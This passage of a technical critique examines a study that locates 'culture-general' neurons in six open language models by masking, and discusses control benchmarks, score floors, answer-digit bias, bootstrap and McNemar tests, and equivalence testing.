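Llama's QNLI result has no asterisk, but masking the culture-general neurons reduced its score from 64.4% to 48.6%, slightly below chance. The test did not count this as significant because masking 4,268 random neurons also reduced the score, to 55.8% on average, and the ten random draws varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Llama was only moderately good at QNLI before masking, and random masking alone removed most of that ability.

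### The specificity contrast for each model

The next table gives the specificity contrast with BLEnD as the target and CommonsenseQA as the control. The last two columns show each loss divided by the difference between the random-masking score and chance. All figures come from the unrounded scores.

| Model | $D_T$ | $D_C$ | Contrast | Share of BLEnD score lost | Share of CommonsenseQA score lost |
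|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 25.6 | 4.1 | 21.6 | 66% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 22.2 | −0.9 | 23.1 | 60% | −2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.6 | 5.6 | 24.0 | 73% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 20.9 | 4.7 | 78% | 39% |
| phi-4 | 28.2 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 74% | 14% |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 22.2 | 7.0 | 15.1 | 68% | 12% |

Masking the culture-general neurons lowered the BLEnD scores of both Gemma-3-12b-it and Llama by 25.6 points, but the damage was more specific to culture in Gemma. Gemma's loss on cultural knowledge was about six times its loss on commonsense reasoning, the control, while Llama's two losses were nearly equal.

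The raw contrast of 4.7 slightly understates how specific the neurons are in Llama. Its BLEnD score had fallen to 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it could not fall much further, while CommonsenseQA had more room to drop. Counting only the part of each score above the guessing level, Llama lost 78% on BLEnD and 39% on CommonsenseQA. Masking still damaged cultural knowledge more, but the loss on CommonsenseQA was so large that the neurons are hardly specific to culture.

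The measured specificity depends heavily on the choice of control. With MRPC in place of CommonsenseQA, the contrast is 26.1 for Gemma-3-12b-it and 24.4 for Llama, so a study that used only MRPC would have found the two sets of neurons about equally specific.

### Whether cultural questions in the controls explain the losses

Yamamoto and colleagues explain the drop on CommonsenseQA by pointing out that some of its questions are about culture, such as "What island country is ferret popular?", whose answer is Great Britain. They make a similar point about QNLI, which includes a question about the first major city on the Rhine. A model can solve QNLI from the sentence it is given, but they suggest that already knowing the answer may help.

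If this is right, part of the drop on the control is a loss of cultural knowledge, so the drop is weaker evidence against the neurons being specific to culture. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers support it with examples rather than a count of the cultural questions in CommonsenseQA. For a rough estimate, suppose masking harmed only those questions, and that each model lost the same share of its score on them as it did on BLEnD. Cultural questions would then have to make up about 10% of CommonsenseQA to produce Gemma-3-12b-it's loss, nearly 20% for phi-4 and Falcon3, and about 50% for Llama.

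All the models answered the same questions, so these figures can't all be right. Cultural questions might account for most of the loss in Gemma-3-12b-it and in Qwen3-14B, where about 13% of the benchmark would have to be cultural. They could account for Llama's loss only if half of the commonsense benchmark were about culture. It is more likely that Llama's set includes neurons with wider uses.

### What each filter contributes

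Step 2 of the pipeline, which subtracts the score without the question, makes the set more specific. When the researchers skipped this step for Gemma-3-12b-it and masked the resulting 6,494 neurons, BLEnD fell to 39.7%, about as far as with the full pipeline. But CommonsenseQA, a control, fell to 70.1% instead of 75.1%, and QNLI, another control, fell to 67.5% instead of 72.8%. The subtraction therefore halved the loss on CommonsenseQA and cut the loss on QNLI by two-thirds, without reducing the damage to cultural knowledge on BLEnD. MRPC, also a control, barely changed either way.

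The CountryRC filter removed very few neurons in some models and many in others. The paper gives the number of neurons in each module, so one can calculate how many candidates step 3 passed on and how many step 4 then dropped. The last two columns show accuracy on the held-out CountryRC questions after masking. Without masking, all six models scored 100%.

| Model | Candidates dropped (approx.) | With the filter | Without the filter |
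|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 70 (1%) | 100% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 75 (0.5%) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 (3%) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 710 (14%) | 96% | 0% |
| phi-4 | 335 (4%) | 100% | 0.1% |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 340 (4%) | 99.6% | 98.3% |

Without the filter, Llama and phi-4 scored zero on CountryRC, which suggests that the masked models had stopped giving usable answers at all. The test has four options, so a model that had only lost track of country names should still be right about a quarter of the time. Yamamoto and colleagues interpret the collapse differently, as confirmation that the filter removes superficial neurons that respond to country names. The filter excluded about as many candidate neurons in Falcon3 as in phi-4, but Falcon3 did almost as well without it, so the collapse probably came from masking particular critical neurons rather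 than from the number masked. In Llama and phi-4, the filter seems to have prevented a general breakdown that would have made the cultural scores meaningless.

The two filters also overlap. When the researchers skipped the subtraction in Gemma-3-12b-it, the CountryRC filter dropped about 1,670 candidates instead of 70, probably because CountryRC is itself multiple-choice, so neurons that handle lettered options score highly on it too.

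The final test, CountryRC, is not very sensitive. In 30 of its 50 problems, the answer is the only country named in the passage. Llama still scored 96% on CountryRC with its culture-general neurons masked, while the same masking reduced its QNLI score to chance.

In a later paper, *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) argue that a single neuron often has several unrelated roles, and that "cultural neurons" mix cultural knowledge with reactions to surface words. A filter like CULNIG's cannot fully solve this problem because it can only keep or drop whole neurons. Zou, Jiao and Hu instead break activations down into a larger number of features, each of which should have a narrower role, and report that removing the cultural features selectively harms performance on cultural tasks.

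### Other ways of scoring the neurons

CULNIG keeps each neuron's largest score over all the tokens in a question. The researchers tried two alternatives on Gemma-3-12b-it. One takes the mean over tokens, and the other uses weights instead of activations, multiplying the neuron's incoming weight vector $w$ by the gradient with respect to $w$. Each selected 8,151 neurons, and masking them had little effect.

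| Scoring method | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 64.2 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.4 | 78.0 |
| Largest value over tokens | 37.9 | 62.0 | 75.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 |
| Mean over tokens | 59.5 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 | 78.2 |
| Weights times gradient | 56.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 74.9 | 78.2 |

The two alternative sets are real examples of the nearly inert set described earlier. They would look better than CULNIG's set if we considered only the controls.

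The two alternatives are close to being the same method. The activation that the researchers score is the product of the weight vector and the input, $a_i=w\cdot x_i$. By the chain rule,

$$w\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial w}=\sum_i (w\cdot x_i)\frac{\partial P}{\partial a_i}=\sum_i a_i\frac{\partial P}{\partial a_i}$$

The right-hand side is the number of tokens times the mean over tokens, so the two methods differ only in that the weight version gives longer questions more influence. Their similar results are therefore one finding rather than two.

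The alternatives did far worse than the largest single value at predicting the damage from masking, which is odd given the theory. Masking sets a neuron to zero at every token, and the first-order estimate of that effect is the sum over all tokens, so the alternatives should have done better. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that only a few tokens carry cultural content and that averaging hides them. The errors of the straight-line approximation may also accumulate over many tokens. Either way, the case for taking the largest value rests on the masking results, since the Taylor expansion does not favour it.

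The choice of score also affects where the culture neurons seem to be. With CULNIG, most of them are in the MLPs of the early and middle layers in all six models. With the alternative scores, most are in the very early and very late MLPs. An earlier method, CAPE, selects neurons by how often they fire on texts from a given culture, and it had found culture neurons in the upper layers. The researchers tried to reproduce CAPE's results on Gemma-3-12b-it but could not separate culture neurons from language neurons. Masking the neurons CAPE selected hardly changed the cultural scores, but the comparison was uneven because CAPE selected only 60 neurons for Danish culture and 2,462 for Chinese, while CULNIG selected 8,087. The original CAPE work had also used a version of the model without instruction training.

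Even with the same scoring method, the neurons selected depend on the questions used to find them. The researchers ran CULNIG again on Gemma-3-12b-it with half of NormAd in place of BLEnD. This run selected 7,989 neurons, but only 1,347 of them were also in the BLEnD set. Masking the NormAd set lowered all four cultural scores, though BLEnD fell only to 47.4%. Masking just the 1,347 shared neurons lowered BLEnD by 9 points and CommonsenseQA by 0.6, so these are perhaps the best candidates for neurons involved in culture in general. Masking the 6,642 neurons found only through NormAd lowered BLEnD by 2 points and the held-out half of NormAd by 5, so many of them may have more to do with judging etiquette or with NormAd's format.

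The researchers also plotted scores on individual questions for three culture-general neurons, from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Each neuron had a positive score on only 20% to 30% of questions, and its high-scoring questions came from many countries and categories. They infer that the neurons encode particular pieces of cultural content and do not act as a general "culture switch" that signals that a question is about culture.

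### The fine-tuning experiment

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can make it worse at others. Yamamoto and colleagues also tested whether avoiding the modules with many culture-general neurons during fine-tuning would protect cultural knowledge. They trained Gemma-3-12b-it on QNLI or MRPC for 600 steps and updated only about 10% of its parameters. In one version, they updated the seven MLPs with the most culture-general neurons. These MLPs were all between layers 7 and 14 and held nearly half of the model's culture-general neurons. In the other version, they updated modules with no culture-general neurons, mainly attention modules and MLPs near the end of the network.

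At the main learning rate, both versions improved at the task they were trained on. Scores on BLEnD and CulturalBench fell when the researchers updated the culture-rich modules but hardly changed when they updated the others. Neither version lost much cultural knowledge at a lower learning rate, while both did at a higher one, where the culture-rich version deteriorated sooner and also failed to improve on QNLI.

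The experiment supports the practical advice to train other modules when possible. It is weaker evidence that the neurons are specific to culture, because the two groups of modules differ in more than their number of culture-general neurons. One group consists of early and middle MLPs, and the other mostly of attention modules and late layers. Updating early and middle MLPs might damage all kinds of factual knowledge, but the researchers tracked only two cultural benchmarks and the two training tasks. Comparing MLPs from the same layers or adding a test of non-cultural facts would help distinguish these possibilities.

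## What CommonsenseQA, QNLI and MRPC can and cannot detect

Switching the control from CommonsenseQA to MRPC made Llama's culture neurons look about as specific as those of Gemma-3-12b-it. This happened because the two benchmarks test different abilities and because MRPC scores can fall only slightly.

### Tasks, sizes and label balance

CommonsenseQA consists of questions about everyday life, such as "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, stream and bottom, and the right answer is bridge. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built it from ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts by relations such as place and cause. They showed crowdworkers one concept (river) and three others with the same relation to it (waterfall, bridge and valley). For each of those three, the workers wrote a question that only it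 answered correctly, then added two more wrong options. The prompt doesn't include the knowledge needed to choose the answer, so the model has to supply it. People scored 88.9% on a sample of 100 questions.

QNLI is one of nine language tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced in *GLUE*. It pairs questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs with single sentences from the same paragraph, and the model must decide whether the sentence contains the answer. For example, "When did the third Digimon series begin?" is paired with a sentence that describes the series' darker tone but gives no date, so the correct response is no. In the raw data, picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would often work. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the cases where the most similar sentence was not the answer, and added an equal number where it was but another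 sentence came close.

In MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, the model decides whether two sentences from news stories mean the same thing. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, ran a classifier over 49,375 candidate pairs and deliberately set it to accept too many. Human raters then judged 5,801 of the accepted pairs and called 67% of them equivalent. The raters applied a loose standard, accepting "Charles O. Prince, 53, was named as Mr. Weill's successor" as a paraphrase of a sentence that also calls Prince a longtime confidant of Weill. Two raters agreed on 84% of pairs, and a third settled the rest.

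The sizes in the table come from two Hugging Face dataset cards, *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)* and *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"*. The balance for MRPC comes from *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

| Benchmark | Training | Validation | Test | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | 1,221 | 1,140 | One correct option in five |
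| QNLI | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 | Half yes, half no |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | 67.5% paraphrases in training and validation together, 66.5% in test |

Yamamoto and colleagues used the validation sets of CommonsenseQA and QNLI, whose test answers are not public. They don't say which split of MRPC they used, but judging by the scores, it was probably the test set. Gemma-3-12b-it's 78.04% is a possible average over four prompts on the test set's 1,725 pairs, but not on the validation set's 408.

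Only CommonsenseQA requires knowledge from outside the prompt. A model that could no longer recall any facts could still do well on QNLI and MRPC, because the prompt contains everything it needs. CULNIG's filters would let through neurons for recalling facts in general, so the only evidence that the culture neurons are more specialised comes from CommonsenseQA.

### Floors and the loss above the floor

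The floor of a benchmark is the score a model can reach without understanding anything, either by guessing or by always giving the most common answer. It is about 20% for CommonsenseQA and about 50% for QNLI. For MRPC, 1,147 of the 1,725 test pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers yes scores 66.5%. Yamamoto and colleagues list the chance rate as 50%, which is correct for random guessing.

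For MRPC, the share of the score lost should therefore count from the floor $F$ instead of from coin-flipping:

$$L=\frac{S_{\text{random}}-S_{\text{chosen}}}{S_{\text{random}}-F}$$

Here $S$ is the score, and $L$ is 0 when masking the chosen neurons does no extra harm and 1 when it reduces the score to the floor.

With random neurons masked, Gemma-3-12b-it scores 59 points above the floor on CommonsenseQA, 25 on QNLI and 12 on MRPC. If masking the culture neurons removed half of the model's ability on each task, CommonsenseQA would fall by 30 points, QNLI by 13 and MRPC by only 6. Small samples make the MRPC loss even harder to detect. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that a comparison of leading models on MRPC could reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 points or more, which is about a seventh of Gemma's 12 points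 above the floor.

The next table gives recomputed MRPC results for all six models. A negative loss means the model did better with the culture-general neurons masked than with random ones masked.

| Model | Random → culture neurons masked | Room above 66.5% | Loss with a floor of 50% | Loss with a floor of 66.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 78.2 → 78.7 | 11.7 | −2% | −4% |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 77.2 → 78.9 | 10.7 | −6% | −15% |
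| Qwen3-14B | 79.6 → 78.7 | 13.1 | 3% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.5 → 69.4 | 4.0 | 6% | 29% |
| phi-4 | 76.0 → 77.0 | 9.5 | −4% | −10% |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 78.6 → 78.4 | 12.1 | 0% | 1% |

The correction changes little for five of the models, which show no sign of serious damage on MRPC. Llama lost only 1.1 points, but that was 29% of the roughly 4 points it had left to lose. This figure is too noisy to prove damage, since Llama's score varied between random draws with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Even so, MRPC gives no assurance that the masking left Llama unharmed. The intact model scored 7.4 points above the floor, and with the culture neurons masked it scored 2.9 above.

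A damaged model doesn't always score at the floor, because its score depends on which answer it defaults to. On MRPC, a model that always answers yes gets 66.5%, one that guesses at random gets 50%, and one that always answers no gets 33.5%. Yamamoto and colleagues had the models answer with a digit, and "1" meant yes on MRPC but no on QNLI. A model that always wrote "1" would score 66.5% on MRPC and about 50% on QNLI. With its culture neurons masked, Llama scored 69.4% on MRPC and 48.6% on QNLI. It would get scores like these if it mostly wrote "1", though other patterns of answers could also produce them. Counting how often Llama wrote each digit would show whether it did.

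MRPC is also usually scored by F1, which combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true paraphrases that the model finds. Wang and colleagues report F1 alongside accuracy because the classes are uneven, but a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 79.9%, even higher than its accuracy. Balanced accuracy is a better choice for a masking study. It averages the accuracy on paraphrases with the accuracy on non-paraphrases, so any constant answer scores exactly 50%.

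### Cultural knowledge inside the controls

Some control questions, like those about ferrets and the Rhine, need cultural knowledge themselves, so a loss on them is not collateral damage. Talmor and colleagues' own examples include others. One asks what geographic area a lizard is likely to be in (correct answer: west Texas), and another asks where you might be if you are buying pork chops at a corner shop (Iowa).

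Talmor and colleagues looked at 100 validation questions and found that 15 drew on a social convention, which gives a rough estimate of how common such questions are. That share is close to what could explain the CommonsenseQA losses of Gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-14B (about 10% and 13%), but far below the roughly 50% that Llama's loss would require. The estimate is rough because a convention such as clapping at a performance holds in many countries, and the lizard question depends on a place but involves no convention.

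Researchers could measure the overlap directly:

1. Before masking anything, have two or more people tag every control question whose answer depends on knowledge of a particular country or culture.
2. Run the model on all the questions, with the chosen neurons masked and with random neurons masked.
3. Compute the loss separately for tagged and untagged questions.
4. Use only the untagged questions as the control, and treat the tagged ones as a small extra test of the target.

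Gemma-3-12b-it loses 4.1 points on CommonsenseQA, or about 50 of the 1,221 validation questions. If the raters tagged 120 questions as cultural and 42 of the 50 lost answers were among them, accuracy would have fallen by 35 points on the tagged questions and by less than one point on the other 1,101. The neurons would then pass the control. If accuracy fell by about 4 points in both groups, cultural content would explain none of the loss. The raters have to tag the questions before they see the results, because if they know which questions the model got wrong, they may find something cultural in each of them.

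Tagging suits QNLI less well. Its sentences come from Wikipedia and are full of names, so removing every item that mentions a place or a people could discard much of the benchmark. Replacing the names with invented ones would work better. If both the question and the sentence refer to an invented river instead of the Rhine, the model can't have prior knowledge of it, so any remaining drop in performance can't come from losing such knowledge. Invented names may make the items harder, so the random-neuron baseline must be measured on the same altered items.

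### What an intact score can miss

A model can sometimes answer correctly using a method that requires little understanding. If masking damages its understanding but not that method, its score will stay about the same.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, looked for such routes in GLUE by shuffling words. They trained three BERT-type models separately on each task. From the examples that a model got right, they took equal numbers of yes and no cases and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. If a task required word order, accuracy should have dropped from 100% to 50%. It dropped to 50.7% on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, but only to 83.9% on MRPC and 89.4% on QNLI.

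Pham and colleagues reported these results using the same formula as the loss above the floor. Shuffling removed 99% of the models' above-floor score on CoLA, 32% on MRPC and 21% on QNLI. The researchers had balanced the classes, so 50% was the right floor for MRPC in their test.

Swapping two nouns had even less effect, although it often changes a sentence's meaning. One QNLI question was about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. When the researchers changed it to how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions, the model was still 99% confident that the paired sentence answered it.

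A masking experiment in the same paper explains part of this. An attention module contains several heads, smaller units that each compare tokens in their own way. Pham and colleagues found 15 heads, out of 144, that linked similar words in the question and the sentence, such as "manage" and "managed". On QNLI examples that the intact model had got right, zeroing these heads reduced accuracy to 75.5%, compared with 97.0% for 15 random heads. About half of the above-floor score depended on matching words. A QNLI score could therefore stay intact because word matching has survived, even if the model's other language abilities have been damaged.

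There are two reasons for caution in applying the word-shuffling results to current models. First, Pham and colleagues trained their models on thousands of examples from each benchmark, so the models could learn its shortcuts, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues only gave their models instructions. Second, shuffled words keep much of their meaning. Pham and colleagues cite studies in which people also coped well with scrambled sentences, so a correct answer to a scrambled question is not in itself a sign of shallow processing.

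Separate evidence suggests that a score in the high seventies on MRPC takes little understanding. On ACL's results page, a 2012 system reaches 77.4% by combining eight metrics from machine translation research, which score a translation by its similarity to a reference text. The intact models in the culture-neuron study scored between 73.9% and 79.9%. The 2012 system had the advantage of being trained on MRPC, so its score doesn't mean it understood text better than these models, but it does suggest how well a system can do using surface similarity alone. The way Dolan and Brockett built the corpus helps explain this, because they required every pair of sentences to share at least three words and report a high average vocabulary overlap of 0.7.

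CommonsenseQA also has shortcuts. When Talmor and colleagues tested a large version of BERT, it correctly answered 78% of questions whose wording hinted at the answer, such as a question about laughing whose answer is "humor". It correctly answered 24% of questions where the answer had to meet two conditions and a wrong option met one of them. Questions with hints made up 35% of their sample. A masked model might still answer the questions with hints while failing many of the harder ones. Reporting the two groups separately would show this and make the control more sensitive without extra work.

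### When masking raises the score

Masking Qwen3-14B's culture-general neurons raised its QNLI score from 71.3% to 76.2%. Masking random neurons left the score at 71.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between draws, so random variation between sets of neurons is unlikely to explain the gain. It is also unlikely that masking 7,340 neurons improved the model's reading comprehension.

More likely, masking changed the model's tendency to answer yes. Qwen3-14B's unmasked score was low compared with phi-4's 89% and Gemma-3-27b-it's 91%. All four QNLI prompts used 0 for yes and 1 for no, the reverse of the usual convention. A model that understood the sentences but favoured one digit would lose points, and masking could reduce that bias.

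Accuracy can rise in this way even while the underlying ability declines. For example, a model might say yes to 48% of the pairs where the sentence contains the answer and 5% of the pairs where it doesn't, which gives an accuracy of 71.5% on a balanced set. After masking, it says yes to 76% and 24%, and its accuracy is 76%. But if its probabilities of yes follow two bell curves of equal width on a suitable scale, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random pair with the answer than to a random pair without it drops from 87% to 84%. The masked model is slightly worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart, and its accuracy rises only because it is less biased towards answering no.

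The same effect could hide real damage, because a model might lose five points through poorer understanding and gain five through a change in its lean toward one answer. Gemma-3-12b-it's lean may change in this way. When the researchers masked random neurons, its QNLI score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across draws, compared with 0.6 on CommonsenseQA. Random masking is unlikely to change the model's reading ability that much while barely affecting its commonsense reasoning.

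Averaging over the four QNLI prompts can't cancel out a preference for one digit, because they all use the digits in the same way. It would if half of the prompts used 1 for yes and the rest used it for no. Researchers can also compute the ranking figure from the example above directly from the model's probabilities, and this figure doesn't depend on how readily the model answers yes.

### MMLU, perplexity and open-ended generation

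MMLU, the test of general knowledge that Ji and colleagues used in 2026, would fill the largest gap in the controls. Like CommonsenseQA, it requires knowledge that the prompt does not contain, but it covers academic subjects such as physics and law. If masking culture neurons also lowered physics scores, the neurons would look more like general fact-recall neurons. MMLU also has four lettered options, as BLEnD's multiple-choice questions do, so it could expose neurons that only help the model pick a letter. Random guessing scores 25%, which leaves plenty of room for damage to show. Some subjects, such as world religions and history, contain cultural material, but the questions are sorted by subject, so researchers can leave those subjects out.

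Perplexity picks up small falls in probability that accuracy misses, and it has no options, answer format or preferred digit to distort it. But it averages over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose masking makes one token in a hundred ten times less likely and leaves the rest unchanged. The average log probability falls by $\ln(10)/100=0.023$, so perplexity rises by only 2.3%, for example from 12.0 to 12.3. If that token is the name or number the sentence is about, the model has lost something important, but perplexity barely changes.

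The choice between perplexity and accuracy may also affect where researchers locate the neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues found culture neurons in lower layers than the work behind CAPE did, and they list that work's use of perplexity as one possible reason.

CommonsenseQA, QNLI and MRPC require only a single letter or digit as an answer, so a model could pass them and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph. Reading a few dozen open-ended outputs is enough to catch a collapse like LLaVA's, after which it produced only end-of-sentence markers.

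Long answers may also be more sensitive to mild damage. If masking adds a 0.1% chance at each token of an error that ruins the answer, a one-token answer fails 0.1% of the time, but a 500-token solution fails 39% of the time. Ji and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are consistent with this. When they masked 4,288 random neurons, the model lost 3% of its above-floor score on MMLU, 7% in coding, 16% on the multilingual benchmark and 19% in maths. Maths and coding both require written solutions, but they also differ from MMLU in difficulty and subject, so length may not fully explain the larger losses.

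The drawback of generation is that the answers are hard to grade automatically. A scorer that accepts only one wording marks correct answers wrong when they are phrased differently, and a scorer that accepts anything close may miss real errors. To check how reliable the automatic scores are, people could grade a random sample of the answers without knowing which neurons were masked.

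## When an unchanged score is evidence of no damage

If masking causes no significant loss on a control benchmark, the model may be unharmed, or the test may have been too weak to detect the harm. The specificity check therefore has to show that any loss is smaller than a stated amount, such as two percentage points.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often conclude that an effect is absent because their result was not significant. A small, noisy test can miss a real difference, which works against researchers in most experiments but in their favour in a masking study, where they hope to find no difference on the controls. Developers who compress language models also hope to find no difference. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none stated in advance how large a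 difference would still count as equal.

### The bootstrap test for culture neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues tested significance with a bootstrap, which imitates the effect of drawing a fresh set of questions. For a benchmark of 1,221 questions, for example, a bootstrap usually draws 1,221 at random with replacement, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all, and then recomputes the scores on the new set. The researchers used 2,000 such samples. Their p-value is the probability that masking random neurons lowers the score at least as much as masking the culture-general neurons.

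They computed this probability twice, once using the average score over ten random sets of neurons and once using the score of a single set picked at random from the ten. They counted a fall as significant only if both p-values were below 0.05.

A high p-value therefore means that random masking often does as much harm as masking the culture neurons. This could be because neither does any harm or because both do a lot. The p-value doesn't measure how much the masked model has lost compared with the intact one.

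The single-set version makes significance very hard to reach when the random sets vary. Each of the ten sets accounts for about a tenth of the bootstrap samples, so if one set does clearly more damage than the culture neurons, the p-value will be about 0.10 or higher, even if the other nine are harmless.

This probably happened in Gemma-3-27b-it. With random neurons masked, its QNLI score averaged 87.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.87 points, compared with 91.4% for the intact model. These figures fit nine random sets that left the score near 91% and one that cut it to about 59%. The averages and standard deviations for CommonsenseQA and CulturalBench fit the same pattern. If so, masking the culture neurons would have had to lower the QNLI score to about 59% for the drop to be statistically significant.

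The noise also hid damage to the targeted knowledge. Masking the culture neurons in Gemma-3-27b-it lowered its CulturalBench score from 81.3% to 69.8%, and even this drop was not statistically significant.

On QNLI, Llama fell 16 points from its intact score, to chance, but the fall has no asterisk for much the same reason. Its score was only 1.2 standard deviations below the random-masking average, and at least one of the random sets probably took Llama close to chance too. On MRPC, Qwen3-14B fell only 1.2 points from its intact score, but that fall was significant because the score was 0.9 points below the random-masking average and the random sets had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

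Researchers can reduce this problem by masking more random sets and reporting each set's score, so readers can see whether one unusual set caused the spread. They should also compare the masked model with the intact one to measure how much ability was lost, because the random baseline only shows whether the chosen neurons matter more than others.

### Comparing answers question by question

The masked and intact models answer the same questions, and on most of them both are right or both are wrong. Only the remaining questions affect the difference in accuracy. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the intact model gets right, and let $c$ be the number that only the masked model gets right. Over $n$ questions, accuracy falls by $(b-c)/n$.

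McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items, checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If masking makes no difference to accuracy overall, each of these questions is as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The statistic then exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

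Suppose masking changes whether the model answers correctly on 122 of the 1,221 CommonsenseQA validation questions, or 10%. If 75 go from right to wrong and 47 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 2.3 points. The statistic is $28^2/122=6.4$, so the loss is significant. If the split is 66 to 56, accuracy falls by 0.8 points and the statistic is 0.8, so the loss is not significant.

The same counts give the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the observed change would typically vary from one sample of questions to another. When the change in accuracy is small, it is approximately

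$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p_d}{n}}$$

where $p_d$ is the share of questions that change between right and wrong. In the example it is $\sqrt{0.10/1221}$, or 0.9 percentage points. If the two models had answered separate samples of questions and both scored about 80%, the standard error would be 1.6 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free", because it needs no extra questions.

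McNemar's test still only tests for a difference, so a result below 3.84 does not show that masking was harmless. The benchmark may have had too few questions to detect the harm.

### The smallest loss a benchmark can detect

In 2020, Card and colleagues estimated the minimum detectable effect for common benchmarks, which is the smallest true difference that McNemar's test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. Their estimates were 1.62 points for MRPC, with 1,725 test pairs, and 0.55 points for QNLI, with 5,463.

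These figures apply to comparisons with the best systems of May 2020, which scored 92.0% on MRPC and 97.5% on QNLI. Card and colleagues used the answers of ten strong models to predict how often a new system and the leader would both be right or both be wrong. Systems this accurate can differ on few questions. Since the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors, the estimates imply that the two systems differ in correctness on only about 6% of MRPC pairs and 2% of QNLI pairs.

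When a masked model scores 75%, 10% of its answers could easily have changed between right and wrong. The minimum detectable effect would then be 2.1 points on MRPC, 1.2 on QNLI and 2.5 on CommonsenseQA, so a true two-point loss on CommonsenseQA would often go undetected. Card and colleagues also warn that significant differences on small benchmarks tend to be exaggerated, because only unusually large observed differences reach significance.

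Standard errors can be too small when questions are related. If several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that correcting for this raised the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. QNLI may need a similar correction, because people wrote several questions about each Wikipedia paragraph.

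Repeated prompts create the same problem. Yamamoto and colleagues asked each control question with four versions of the instructions, so the four answers to a question are not independent. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used six paraphrases of most questions to measure how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. To account for this dependence, Kaplan used a bootstrap that resampled whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. A masking study can do the same with its prompt versions.

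Kaplan also checked the method where the true difference was known to be zero, by having each model answer every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers. On one group of questions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the expected 5%. Researchers who mask neurons could run a similar check by treating one random set of neurons as the chosen set and testing it against the other random sets.

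None of this requires new statistics. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of language models, and describes every routine in it as decades old.

### Testing for equivalence

*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical test on a sample can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. A test can, however, show that the difference is small. Researchers first set an equivalence margin, the largest loss that will still count as no meaningful damage. Lakens recommends then using two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and one to rule out an equally large gain. If both succeed, the scores count as equivalent.

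Researchers can compute a 90% confidence interval for the loss and check whether the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because this check is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

Suppose the margin is 2 points and, as before, 10% of 1,221 questions change between right and wrong. The standard error is 0.9 points, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or about 1.5 points, on either side of the observed loss. If the observed loss is 0.3 points, the interval runs from −1.2 to 1.8, where negative numbers are gains. The whole interval is within the margin, so the model passes.

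If the observed loss is 1 point, the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5. The loss isn't statistically significant, but the true loss could still be more than 2 points, so a researcher couldn't conclude from this result that there was no meaningful damage.

The next table applies the same margin and 10% rate to three benchmark sizes. MRPC's validation set has 408 questions, CommonsenseQA's has 1,221 and QNLI's has 5,463. "Pass" means the whole interval is within 2 points of zero, and "fail" means the whole interval is above 2.

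| Observed loss | 408 questions | 1,221 questions | 5,463 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.3 to 2.9: unclear | −1.2 to 1.8: pass | −0.4 to 1.0: pass |
| 1.0 | −1.6 to 3.6: unclear | −0.5 to 2.5: unclear | 0.3 to 1.7: pass |
| 2.0 | −0.6 to 4.6: unclear | 0.5 to 3.5: unclear | 1.3 to 2.7: unclear |
| 4.1 | 1.5 to 6.7: unclear | 2.6 to 5.6: fail | 3.4 to 4.8: fail |

With 408 questions, the interval extends 2.6 points on each side, so even an observed loss of zero would not show equivalence within 2 points. A benchmark of that size could show it only if masking changed far fewer answers.

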